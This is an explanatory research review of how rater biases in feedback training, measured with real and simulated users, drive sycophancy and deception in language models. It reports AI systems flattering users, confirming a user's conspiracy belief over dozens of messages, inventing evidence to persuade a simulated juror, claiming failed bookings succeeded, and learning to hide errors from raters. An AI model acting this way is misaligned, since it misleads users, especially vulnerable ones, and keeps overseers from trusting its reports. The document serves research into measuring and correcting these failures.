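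The simulated users also varied far less than the people they represented. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. The therapy-talk environment, where the trained models distinguished gameable users from others so well, simulates this kind of conversation. Real people in distress probably give messier cues than a language model writing from a short character description.

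The simulated users' messages flattered the model much more than people's did, averaging 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy compared with 1.2. But when ranking the models, the simulated users gave a model's sycophancy about as much weight as people did. GPT-4o was therefore a fair substitute for people, at least on average, on the bias that matters most for feedback training.

In longer conversations, when a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and the user then tended to flatter it more in turn. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after being flattered. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss the spiral of mutual agreement seen with real ones. However, the effects from one turn to the next were small, and the data show only correlations.

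### Who objects to a wrong answer

A simulated user who objects too rarely makes bad answers look more rewarding than they are, and one who objects too often does the reverse. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) measured objections in 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT chats. In each conversation, the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real user's message.

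Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated users pushed back after 27.1% of both. Splitting the conversations by whether the assistant was right explains this odd result:

| Share who pushed back | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant correctly challenges the user | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Assistant wrongly challenges the user | 23.8% | 48.8% |
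| Assistant correctly endorses the user's view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Assistant wrongly endorses the user's view | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly reacted to whether the assistant agreed with them, while simulated users mostly reacted to whether it was right, even when that meant arguing against the view they were supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing can ever fall into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained what was wrong with it.

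The last row matters most for feedback training. When the assistant endorsed a mistake, about one real user in eight objected, compared with more than half of the simulated ones. A reward based on these simulated users would penalise that kind of sycophancy much more heavily than real users do, and an experiment that used them would underestimate how much reward it would get from real users.

The measured pushback rates for real users are probably somewhat too low. They cover only users who wrote another message, and some who disagreed may have left without replying. A language model identified the pushback, and it found fewer than half of the disagreements in a separate test set. The same model judged whether the assistant was correct, so which answers count as wrong depends partly on a model closely related to the simulator. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole 46-point gap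 between real and simulated users.

Different simulators made different errors. In a smaller set of about 200 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements much as people did, but objected more than twice as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected less often than people. GPT-6 Luna didn't become more sensitive to disagreement when it was shown examples of real users' reactions. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown reduced its objections to wrongly endorsed views from 57% to 41%, which is still far too many.

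### Too kind about service

Simulated users were too generous on a different kind of task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks with an AI agent, then fill in a survey. They ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customers.

GPT-5.1 also completed the survey for the conversations people had held. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the rating scale, and its scores for how human the agent seemed were too high by 55%. It was slightly stricter than the people about whether the agent had completed the task.

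The simulated customers were easier to serve as well. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators in general gave more information up front and complained less. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Across these results and those from WildChat, language models simulating users rate the experience of talking to an assistant too generously but judge its facts too strictly. The generosity may do little harm in training, because adding the same bonus to every reply doesn't change which one scores highest. Strictness about facts does change which one scores highest, because it penalizes only wrong answers.

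The real customers, by contrast, were bad at telling whether the agent had done its job. An automatic check compared the company's database at the end of each conversation with the outcome the task called for. Customers judged the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed this check and about 67% of those that passed. The check sometimes fails an agent that found another acceptable solution or correctly refused a request. But customers couldn't see the database. They were in the same position as the simulated users of the failed booking tool, whose ratings taught a model to claim that bookings had gone through. For that experiment at least, the assumption about users looks realistic.

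### Some groups fit worse than others

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria with simulated users on 18 shopping tasks from the same benchmark. It measured whether the agent completed the task, not whether the user approved, so its results are only indirect evidence about feedback.

The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded with a user simulated by GPT-4o. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded with only 39% of Americans. Part of this may be a statistical artefact. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and if the agent failed all five, it had probably been a little unlucky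 and would tend to do better in any new runs.

The differences between groups don't have this problem, because everyone faced the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among younger participants, the simulation was also less accurate for Indians than for speakers of Standard American English.

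A person's dialect is visible from their first message, so a model could in principle treat speakers of different dialects differently. The study gives no reason to think that a model can mislead some groups more easily than others, but it suggests that a developer who tests only on simulated users could miss a problem that mainly affects one group.

### Checking the simulators

Researchers have proposed several scores for how closely a simulated user resembles a real one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether these scores catch serious faults. They took a simulated user that worked with AI agents on projects such as websites and games, and sabotaged it in ten ways. They told one version to approve broken work, another to favour a particular agent, and another to pursue a different goal.

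They then applied four published sets of measures to the original and sabotaged versions. Three sets each detected five or six of the ten faults, and the fourth, adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, detected none. No set detected the favouritism, and some combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had designed them after seeing what the others missed.

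Simulated users who approve bad work would distort an experiment on feedback training. A good realism score on the older measures is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user approves work as a real user would.

These problems affect the original targeting experiment less than one might expect, because Williams and colleagues wrote the gameable users' preferences into the simulation instead of having a language model guess them. Finding out whether real users have such preferences requires data from real products.

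### Thumbs-up at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has described how its sycophantic update to GPT-4o got through testing in April 2025. Several changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had each looked beneficial when tried separately. Combined, they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. The company released the update because people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users.

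An earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Both accounts are consistent with a rater who enjoys flattery at first, but neither includes figures.

The episode is evidence only about users on average. OpenAI's trial compared aggregate measures, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to mislead 2% of users while pleasing everyone else would have passed with a slightly better score. OpenAI doesn't directly address such targeting, but it says that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

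Meta's experience with social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger helps to explain why thumbs-up data misleads. *CharacterFlywheel* gives several reasons for not training directly on predicted thumbs-up. One is that users tend to give a thumbs-up to goodbyes and long final answers. Another is that the predictors relied too heavily on the user's earlier mood. Someone who has been enjoying a conversation is likely to approve the next message whatever it contains, so a predictor can do well without taking that message into account.

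A reward model trained on user conversations scored replies from V12, one version of the chatbot, higher about 71% of the time. This was a record for the project, but in a live test people engaged with V12 less than with the version it was meant to replace. Its replies had also become full of emojis. The developers afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, answers that satisfied an automatic judge also persuaded people, but V12 shows that real users don't always respond well to what a model has learned to produce.

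The emojis had a second cause. When the developers hid them from the reward model so that it could not favour them, the average number per reply still more than doubled during training. The developers concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A habit can therefore grow during training even if raters have not rewarded it.

### Vulnerable people in real conversations

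The most direct evidence about vulnerable users comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. They looked for ones that might leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards.

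Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Distorted beliefs usually came from sycophancy rather than from Claude making things up. In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed over dozens of messages that a user was the target of a conspiracy, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. More often than not, users sought this confirmation and built on it.

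The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. These ratings came from real users, and training on such feedback would exploit this pattern. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher on test prompts.

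The size of the effect on ratings is harder to interpret. People who press the button are self-selected, and they may rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones whatever the AI says. *CharacterFlywheel* found large differences of this kind between activities. If the same is true of Claude's users, some of the extra approval is due to the subject of the conversation rather than the risky replies.

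About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Risky replies were more common when users were more vulnerable, and so were signs that the user had been harmed, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them.

This could be targeting, but there are simpler explanations. People in a crisis ask about subjects where Claude makes this kind of mistake more often than it does when helping someone fix a spreadsheet. The two measurements also overlap, since a user who describes an elaborate persecution will probably count as vulnerable, and Claude can confirm a persecution only if a user describes one. Showing that Claude targets vulnerable users would require knowing how it would have answered the same request from someone who seemed less vulnerable.

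The study does make it look easier for a model to identify vulnerable users, which is one condition for targeting them. The classifier recognised vulnerability from a single conversation, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale, but the result suggests that conversations contain cues a model could detect.

But the rarer gameable users are, the more distinctive a cue must be for a harmful reply to earn more approval on average than a harmless one. If gameable users were as rare as these severely vulnerable conversations, and the approval rates in the worked example still applied, the cue would have to be about 350 times as common among them as among everyone else. A clear enough description of a crisis might well be that distinctive. Vulnerable people are not necessarily gameable, though, and many presumably prefer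 honest help.

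## How does a measured rater bias become a prediction about a trained model?

If raters favour agreeing answers in 60% of comparisons, a model trained on those comparisons might agree with users slightly more often than before, or almost always. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how the raters' bias affects the model. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it, and derive how training changes the share that agree.

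### From choices to rewards

The InstructGPT reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict choices from the difference between two scores. Turned around, the same formula recovers that difference from choices. If P is the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B, then

> r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

A preference of 60% means a score difference of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. At 45% the difference is about −0.20, and at 50% it is zero. The choices determine only the differences between scores, because adding 10 to every score would change no prediction.

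Shapira and colleagues consider an ideal reward model, trained on unlimited comparisons and free to give any score. For each prompt, they calculate the reward gap, which is positive when agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. They measure rater bias using only pairs with one answer of each kind. They convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer into ln(P / (1 − P)), then average over pairs, giving more weight to answers the model is more likely to write. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this bias equals the reward gap.

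### From rewards to behaviour

Training then raises the reward while a penalty holds the model near its starting point, here called the base model. Let k be the strength of optimisation, which is 1 divided by the penalty weight β used earlier, so a larger k lets the model move further. The policy that best balances reward and penalty has a simple form:

> new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(k × reward) ÷ Z

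Z is the average of exp(k × reward) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training to this optimum makes some of the base model's answers more common and others less common, but adds no new answers.

The central theorem follows from that formula. Let g be 1 for an answer that shows some behaviour and 0 for an answer that doesn't. The change in how often the behaviour occurs is

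> Cov(g, exp(k × reward)) ÷ Z

where Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high exponentiated reward. The theorem holds for any behaviour, and the reason for the high reward makes no difference.

For agreement, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two groups. If the base model agrees with probability p, the change is

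> p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) ÷ Z

M₁ is the average of exp(k × reward) among agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average among correcting answers. When k is small, the sign of M₁ − M₀ depends only on the difference in average reward between the two groups.

Suppose all agreeing answers to a prompt earn one reward, all correcting answers earn another, and the base model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs, we can set the correcting reward to 0 and the agreeing reward to ln(1.5). At strength 1, M₁ is 1.5, M₀ is 1 and Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The rate of agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1.15, or about 9 percentage points. Odds are easier to work with at other strengths, because training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 for each unit of k.

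| Raters prefer the agreeing answer in | Before training | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 30% | 39% | 76% |
| 45% of pairs | 30% | 26% | 14% |

At strength 5 the model agrees 76% of the time, while raters preferred agreement in 60% of comparisons. A modest majority among raters can produce a strong tendency in the model, or remove most of an existing tendency if the majority prefers the opposite behavior.

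The prediction also depends on the starting rate. With the same raters, a base model that agrees only 1% of the time would reach about 7% at strength 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model with high confidence in its facts is largely protected. This is true of the increase in percentage points, but the new rate is still about seven times the original.

### When answers differ in reward

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the threshold is exactly 50%. Rewards for real answers vary within each group, so the share of comparisons that agreement wins no longer determines whether training makes the model agree more or less. Two made-up variations on the 60% case illustrate this.

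In one case, nine out of ten agreeing answers still win against a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only 1% of the time. In the other, one correction in 20 is excellent, and raters prefer it to an ordinary correction 95% of the time.

| | Pairs won by agreement | Reward gap | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers in a group equally good | 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 76% |
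| A tenth of agreeing answers are clumsy | 54% | −0.09 | 37% | 75% |
| One correction in 20 is excellent | 57% | +0.26 | 25% | almost 0% |

The clumsy answers make the average reward gap negative even though raters usually choose agreement. Shapira and colleagues give a general proof that this can happen. But the negative gap correctly predicts whether agreement rises or falls only for very weak optimisation, because training soon removes the clumsy answers and leaves the agreeing answers that raters like. In the last row, the gap is positive but agreement falls, because optimisation concentrates on the excellent corrections. The best answers in each group matter more as optimisation gets stronger, so a survey that showed raters only typical answers could get the direction wrong.

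The threshold also moves when no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which preferences run in a circle: raters prefer answer C to B, B to D, and D to C. The bias comes out at +0.32, but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07. They also prove a guarantee. Suppose every relevant probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted model's average error on the mixed pairs is ε. Then

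> reward gap ≥ bias − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 2 percentage points can reduce the average log-odds of preferring agreement by up to 0.22. A uniform 60% preference for agreement, which is 0.41 in log-odds, would still be there after that reduction, but a 55% preference, which is 0.20, might not.

### Choosing the best of several answers

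Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers from the base model and keeping the one that scores highest. For this best-of-N method, let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change in a behaviour is then

> N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of answers. In the 60% example, all agreeing answers outrank all corrections, so the method returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one. With four draws, that happens 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. A 51% preference would give the same result, because the size of the majority doesn't affect the ranking. With the 45% preference, the method returns an agreeing answer only if all four draws are agreeing answers, which happens less than 1% of the time. Small errors in measuring rater preferences near 50% therefore matter much more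 for best-of-N than for penalised training.

### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are using questions from the sycophancy tests by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's position in half of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

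The rewards favoured correction on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of them. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across the three reward models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Several features of the experiment make the 30% to 40% uncertain. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models may just give higher scores to an encouraging tone. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't control for length. Some of the prompts contain no false belief. In one, the user asks what the model's favourite colour is and guesses blue. In another prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer. If prompts from that template count towards the total, some of the positive gaps come from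 rewarding agreement with a user who is right.

They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts drift. They split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

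This support is weaker than it seems because the reward model used to measure each gap was also used to select the winning answers, so some match was almost guaranteed. The test shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to answers another model gives without instructions, but it checks only the direction of the drift and used no human ratings. The reinforcement learning result is also a little awkward, because sycophancy rose even though most prompts had negative gaps. A few large positive gaps could explain that, as could a difference between the rewards used in the two procedures.

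Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If so, users would be worse sources of feedback than independent raters on such prompts.

### A penalty for agreeing

The formula also gives the smallest correction that would stop agreement from growing. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

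> penalty = (1 / k) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative

In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.41, equal to the reward gap, and agreement stays at 30%. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would have reached. A single penalty for all such prompts is more practical and keeps average agreement from rising.

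The correction needs a program that detects agreement, and a list of prompts where the user is wrong. Training would tend to exploit the detector's mistakes. For instance, the model might learn to endorse a belief so softly that the detector misses it. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

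### Training against a simulated juror

The theory treats the raters' preferences as given. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* describes an experiment that varied the person being persuaded, or at least a simulation of one. The researchers used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and argued for conviction over three rounds. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported a probability of guilt after each round. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

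> final probability of guilt − starting probability of guilt

Because the evidence was fixed, invented details were easy to identify. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited footage from a pub's surveillance camera that was not in the evidence.

A neutral juror started out 50% certain of guilt and a stubborn one 10%, with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. The prosecutor learned to use false information more often against the stubborn juror than against the neutral one. Training the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the stubborn juror's average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86, so the juror ended up about 96% certain of guilt on average.

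We can't yet conclude that sceptical raters cause models to lie. The researchers had told both jurors that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The stubborn juror had also been told to wait for "compelling, specific, and well-supported proof", which an invented document provides to someone who can't question whether it exists. The model could also earn more reward from the stubborn juror, whose belief could rise by 90 points, than from the neutral juror, whose belief could rise by only 50. A rater who was stubborn about where the evidence came from might have had the opposite effect.

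The researchers also estimated something close to the covariance in Shapira and colleagues' theorem. Across 8,800 games, they correlated the use of 42 persuasion tactics with the juror's final belief, controlling for differences between cases, prompts and models. Legitimate tactics such as logical argument were linked to higher belief, but misrepresenting evidence, giving false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations. Use of these three tactics also grew the most in training. This match is encouraging for the theorem, but it is only a rough test because many of the games came from models instructed to use a particular tactic.

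### Deception or hallucination

An invented claim may be deception, if the model can tell it is unsupported, or hallucination, if it can't. To separate the two, the researchers collected 100 invented claims from each model at each of three points in training, then asked the model at each point whether the claims were true. In one version, they gave it only the case and the evidence. In the other, they replayed the conversation up to the invented claim, then had the judge interrupt to ask for a truthful answer.

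Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, but models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of claims. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of the conversation than outside it. The researchers conclude that both deception and hallucination were present. A model that recognises a claim as false when asked may not have been using that knowledge when it wrote the claim, so the test probably overstates deception, if anything.

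Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfectly accurate at it but barely changed the number of misaligned tactics per game. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic cut the number by more than half in both models tested. With this penalty, however, persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, and distortions of the evidence were harder to remove than coercive language. The method is similar to the agreement penalty, with a language model as the detector. Human reviewers agreed with the detector 95% of the time in a check of 30 games.

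### What has to come from real raters

The most important input is how often people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a rough estimate. In most of the comparisons they analysed, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. In the rest, only one did, so we can calculate how often raters chose it and use that share in the worked example, again starting from 30%.

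| | Raters chose the inappropriately agreeing answer | Predicted agreement, strength 1 | Predicted agreement, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 37% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 35% | 56% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 30% | 32% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, partly because a language model decided which answers agreed inappropriately. It flagged 42% of the answers in a subset, while another grader flagged 31%. The answers in a pair also differed in other ways, so raters may have preferred an answer that accepts a false claim because it was better written. The theory requires the bias for each kind of prompt, and pooling all the prompts hides differences in its direction. Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement on invalid moral claims, but slightly favoured the less agreeable answer when a claim was invalid and the user seemed open to correction.

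The spread of rewards within each group should also come from people, because the best answers can decide the direction. Measuring it would require asking many raters about many answers to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues used reward models instead. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to stressed or tired raters would absorb any lasting shift in their choices, however many labels a developer collected. Researchers usually assume that raters' preferences are stable. They also commonly make assumptions about what raters can check, and in the Old Bailey experiment, what raters could check may have mattered more than their stubbornness.

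Two other inputs don't require raters. The developer sets the strength of optimisation, although real training may stop well short of the ideal policy. The starting rate of agreement can be measured on the model itself, and it varies widely. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that post-trained models followed a wrong suggestion placed before the question on 12% to 52% of the items they could otherwise answer correctly. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%. Preference training made one family of models less likely to back down under a bare objection and another more likely. The theory allows for both outcomes, but the study didn't measure the reward gaps needed to test whether the theory predicts them.

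Good measurements of raters could still miss a cause of drift in the trained model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its preference data. After preference training, the model abandoned 32% of its correct answers under pressure, up from 12%. Yet only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

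The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels lowered that rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

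No human rater had chosen between those answers, and the data contained almost no pairs from which to calculate the bias. The covariance theorem could still hold, since training evidently did favour agreement, but it did so by favouring a general resemblance to the large model. The same thing could presumably happen with human raters who have no preference for flattery, if they prefer the more capable model's answers and that model also gives in more easily.

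## Which models of the rater fit the measurements?

A rater who approves a wrong answer may have made a careless mistake, lacked the evidence to judge it, liked its confident prose, or changed their mind while talking to the model. They may also belong to a small group who would approve almost any friendly answer. The thumbs-up looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, extra time helps a rater who lacked evidence but not one who enjoys flattery.

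### Errors that average out

Researchers often call the noisy but faithful rater "Boltzmann-rational". This rater values both answers correctly but chooses between them with some randomness. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a rationality parameter, β (not the penalty weight in training, which is also called β). When β is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and as β grows, the rater picks the better answer more reliably. If raters behave this way, mistakes should be common between answers of similar quality and rare between a good answer and a bad one, and no other feature of the answers should predict mistakes.

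Mistakes like these shrink the fitted difference in reward between two answers without changing which one scores higher. Suppose raters would choose the better answer 80% of the time, but a fifth of their labels are reversed at random. The better answer then wins 68% of comparisons, and that difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in the HH-RLHF data before training two small reward models. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality, yet scores correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39) than they did with clean labels (0.16). A reward model that favours long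 answers therefore does not prove that raters favoured them.

The most direct test for noise is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched the PRISM ratings for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's stock greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs, or if the median leaves out people who were never inconsistent.

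In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. In four other pairs, one request was clearly worse, and people rated the milder one more than 15 points higher only 7.9% of the time. This is roughly what the noisy model predicts, since people rated equivalent requests inconsistently but seldom reversed a real difference in harm.

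It doesn't predict that errors will lean in one direction, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that they did. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, but the rating scale alone could produce some of this pattern. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary their scores, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. Strict raters aren't necessarily accurate either, and the researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

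### Judging from what is visible

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a sensible rater sees only part of what an AI system did. Their rater observes something, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what may have happened. The rater then judges by

> apparent value = average true value of everything that may have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks it is

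and chooses between two apparent values with the usual Boltzmann randomness. Ordinary RLHF treats those choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise apparent value.

Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and the installation fails. The rater values a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, because somebody will have to track the hidden one down later. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater thinks there was a hidden failure with probability p, and otherwise that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. The apparent value of that log is therefore −6p, so hiding the error scores higher than showing it whenever p is below 0.83. This is true even though the rater knows that assistants can hide errors and weighs that possibility sensibly.

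Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the system looks better than the alternative because the rater overestimates it more. In the opposite failure, "overjustification", the system gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may assume that the assistant skipped it, and the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants, so scepticism can also make the system worse. They prove that when the same events always look the same to the rater, a system that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two failures compared with a truly best system that doesn't look best.

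Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In small simulations, a method given the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF didn't, although the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. Small errors in the assumed beliefs do little damage if the ratings contain enough information, which they sometimes don't. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, ratings can reveal only an average value for the two cases, however many are collected.

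Many of the measurements fit a rater with limited information. Judges who couldn't read the source text mostly failed because they couldn't get the key evidence, and customers who couldn't see an airline's database couldn't tell whether the agent had done its job. Learning the correct answers made people warier of a bad adviser, and more so as the evidence accumulated. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. When people weren't given the correct answers, there was no such trend. A purely noisy rater would have kept making mistakes at the same rate.

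Other results fit the theory less well. In a survey after the last conversation, students who had never seen the correct answers rated the consistently wrong adviser as making more errors than the consistently right one, 4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Yet the two advisers had been about equally persuasive on the final question. The students had apparently noticed some of the evidence but not acted on it, whereas the rater in the theory uses all of it.

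The theory also leaves out the case that matters most for chatbots. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on events, not on how the system describes them, but a rater judging a language model's answer sees mostly text the model itself produced. Their results therefore apply directly to agents that work out of the rater's sight, but only by analogy to a persuasive explanation whose claims the rater can see in full.

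Raters may approve persuasive wrong answers because they lack information or because they like persuasive writing. Researchers could test this by showing raters plain and persuasive versions of the same wrong answers with three minutes, thirty minutes or verified quotations. If the extra time or the quotations lowered approval of the persuasive versions to the level of the plain ones, the raters had lacked information. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations, since its raters had the whole passage but not enough time to read it.

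### A steady lean

Raters still favour some features of answers when no information is hidden from them. People who described a quarrel rated a reply higher when it took their side, even though there was no missing document they needed to see. In the PRISM follow-up, sycophantic conversations scored higher even with length held constant. A systematic bias of this kind adds a fixed amount to the appeal of an answer with the favoured feature, so collecting more ratings measures the bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

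The rationality parameter can't absorb it. If raters choose the worse of two answers 75% of the time, the fitted difference in score is

> ln(3) / β

in favour of the worse answer. Making β smaller, to express less faith in the raters, changes the size of this number and never its sign.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore gave each comparison its own β. A language model acting as judge estimated the probability D that a known cognitive bias lay behind the rater's choice, and they set

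> β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Suppose three raters make the biased choice and one makes the sound choice. If the judge's estimates lead to a β of 0.1 for each biased choice and 0.9 for the sound one, the biased choices pull on the score with a combined weight of 0.3, and the sound answer wins.

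The method was tested on puzzles that tend to mislead people. In the best-known one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. On a collection of about 29,000 such test cases, with three biased labels for every sound one, the model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.7% after training in the usual way, and 67.6% after training with adjustable β.

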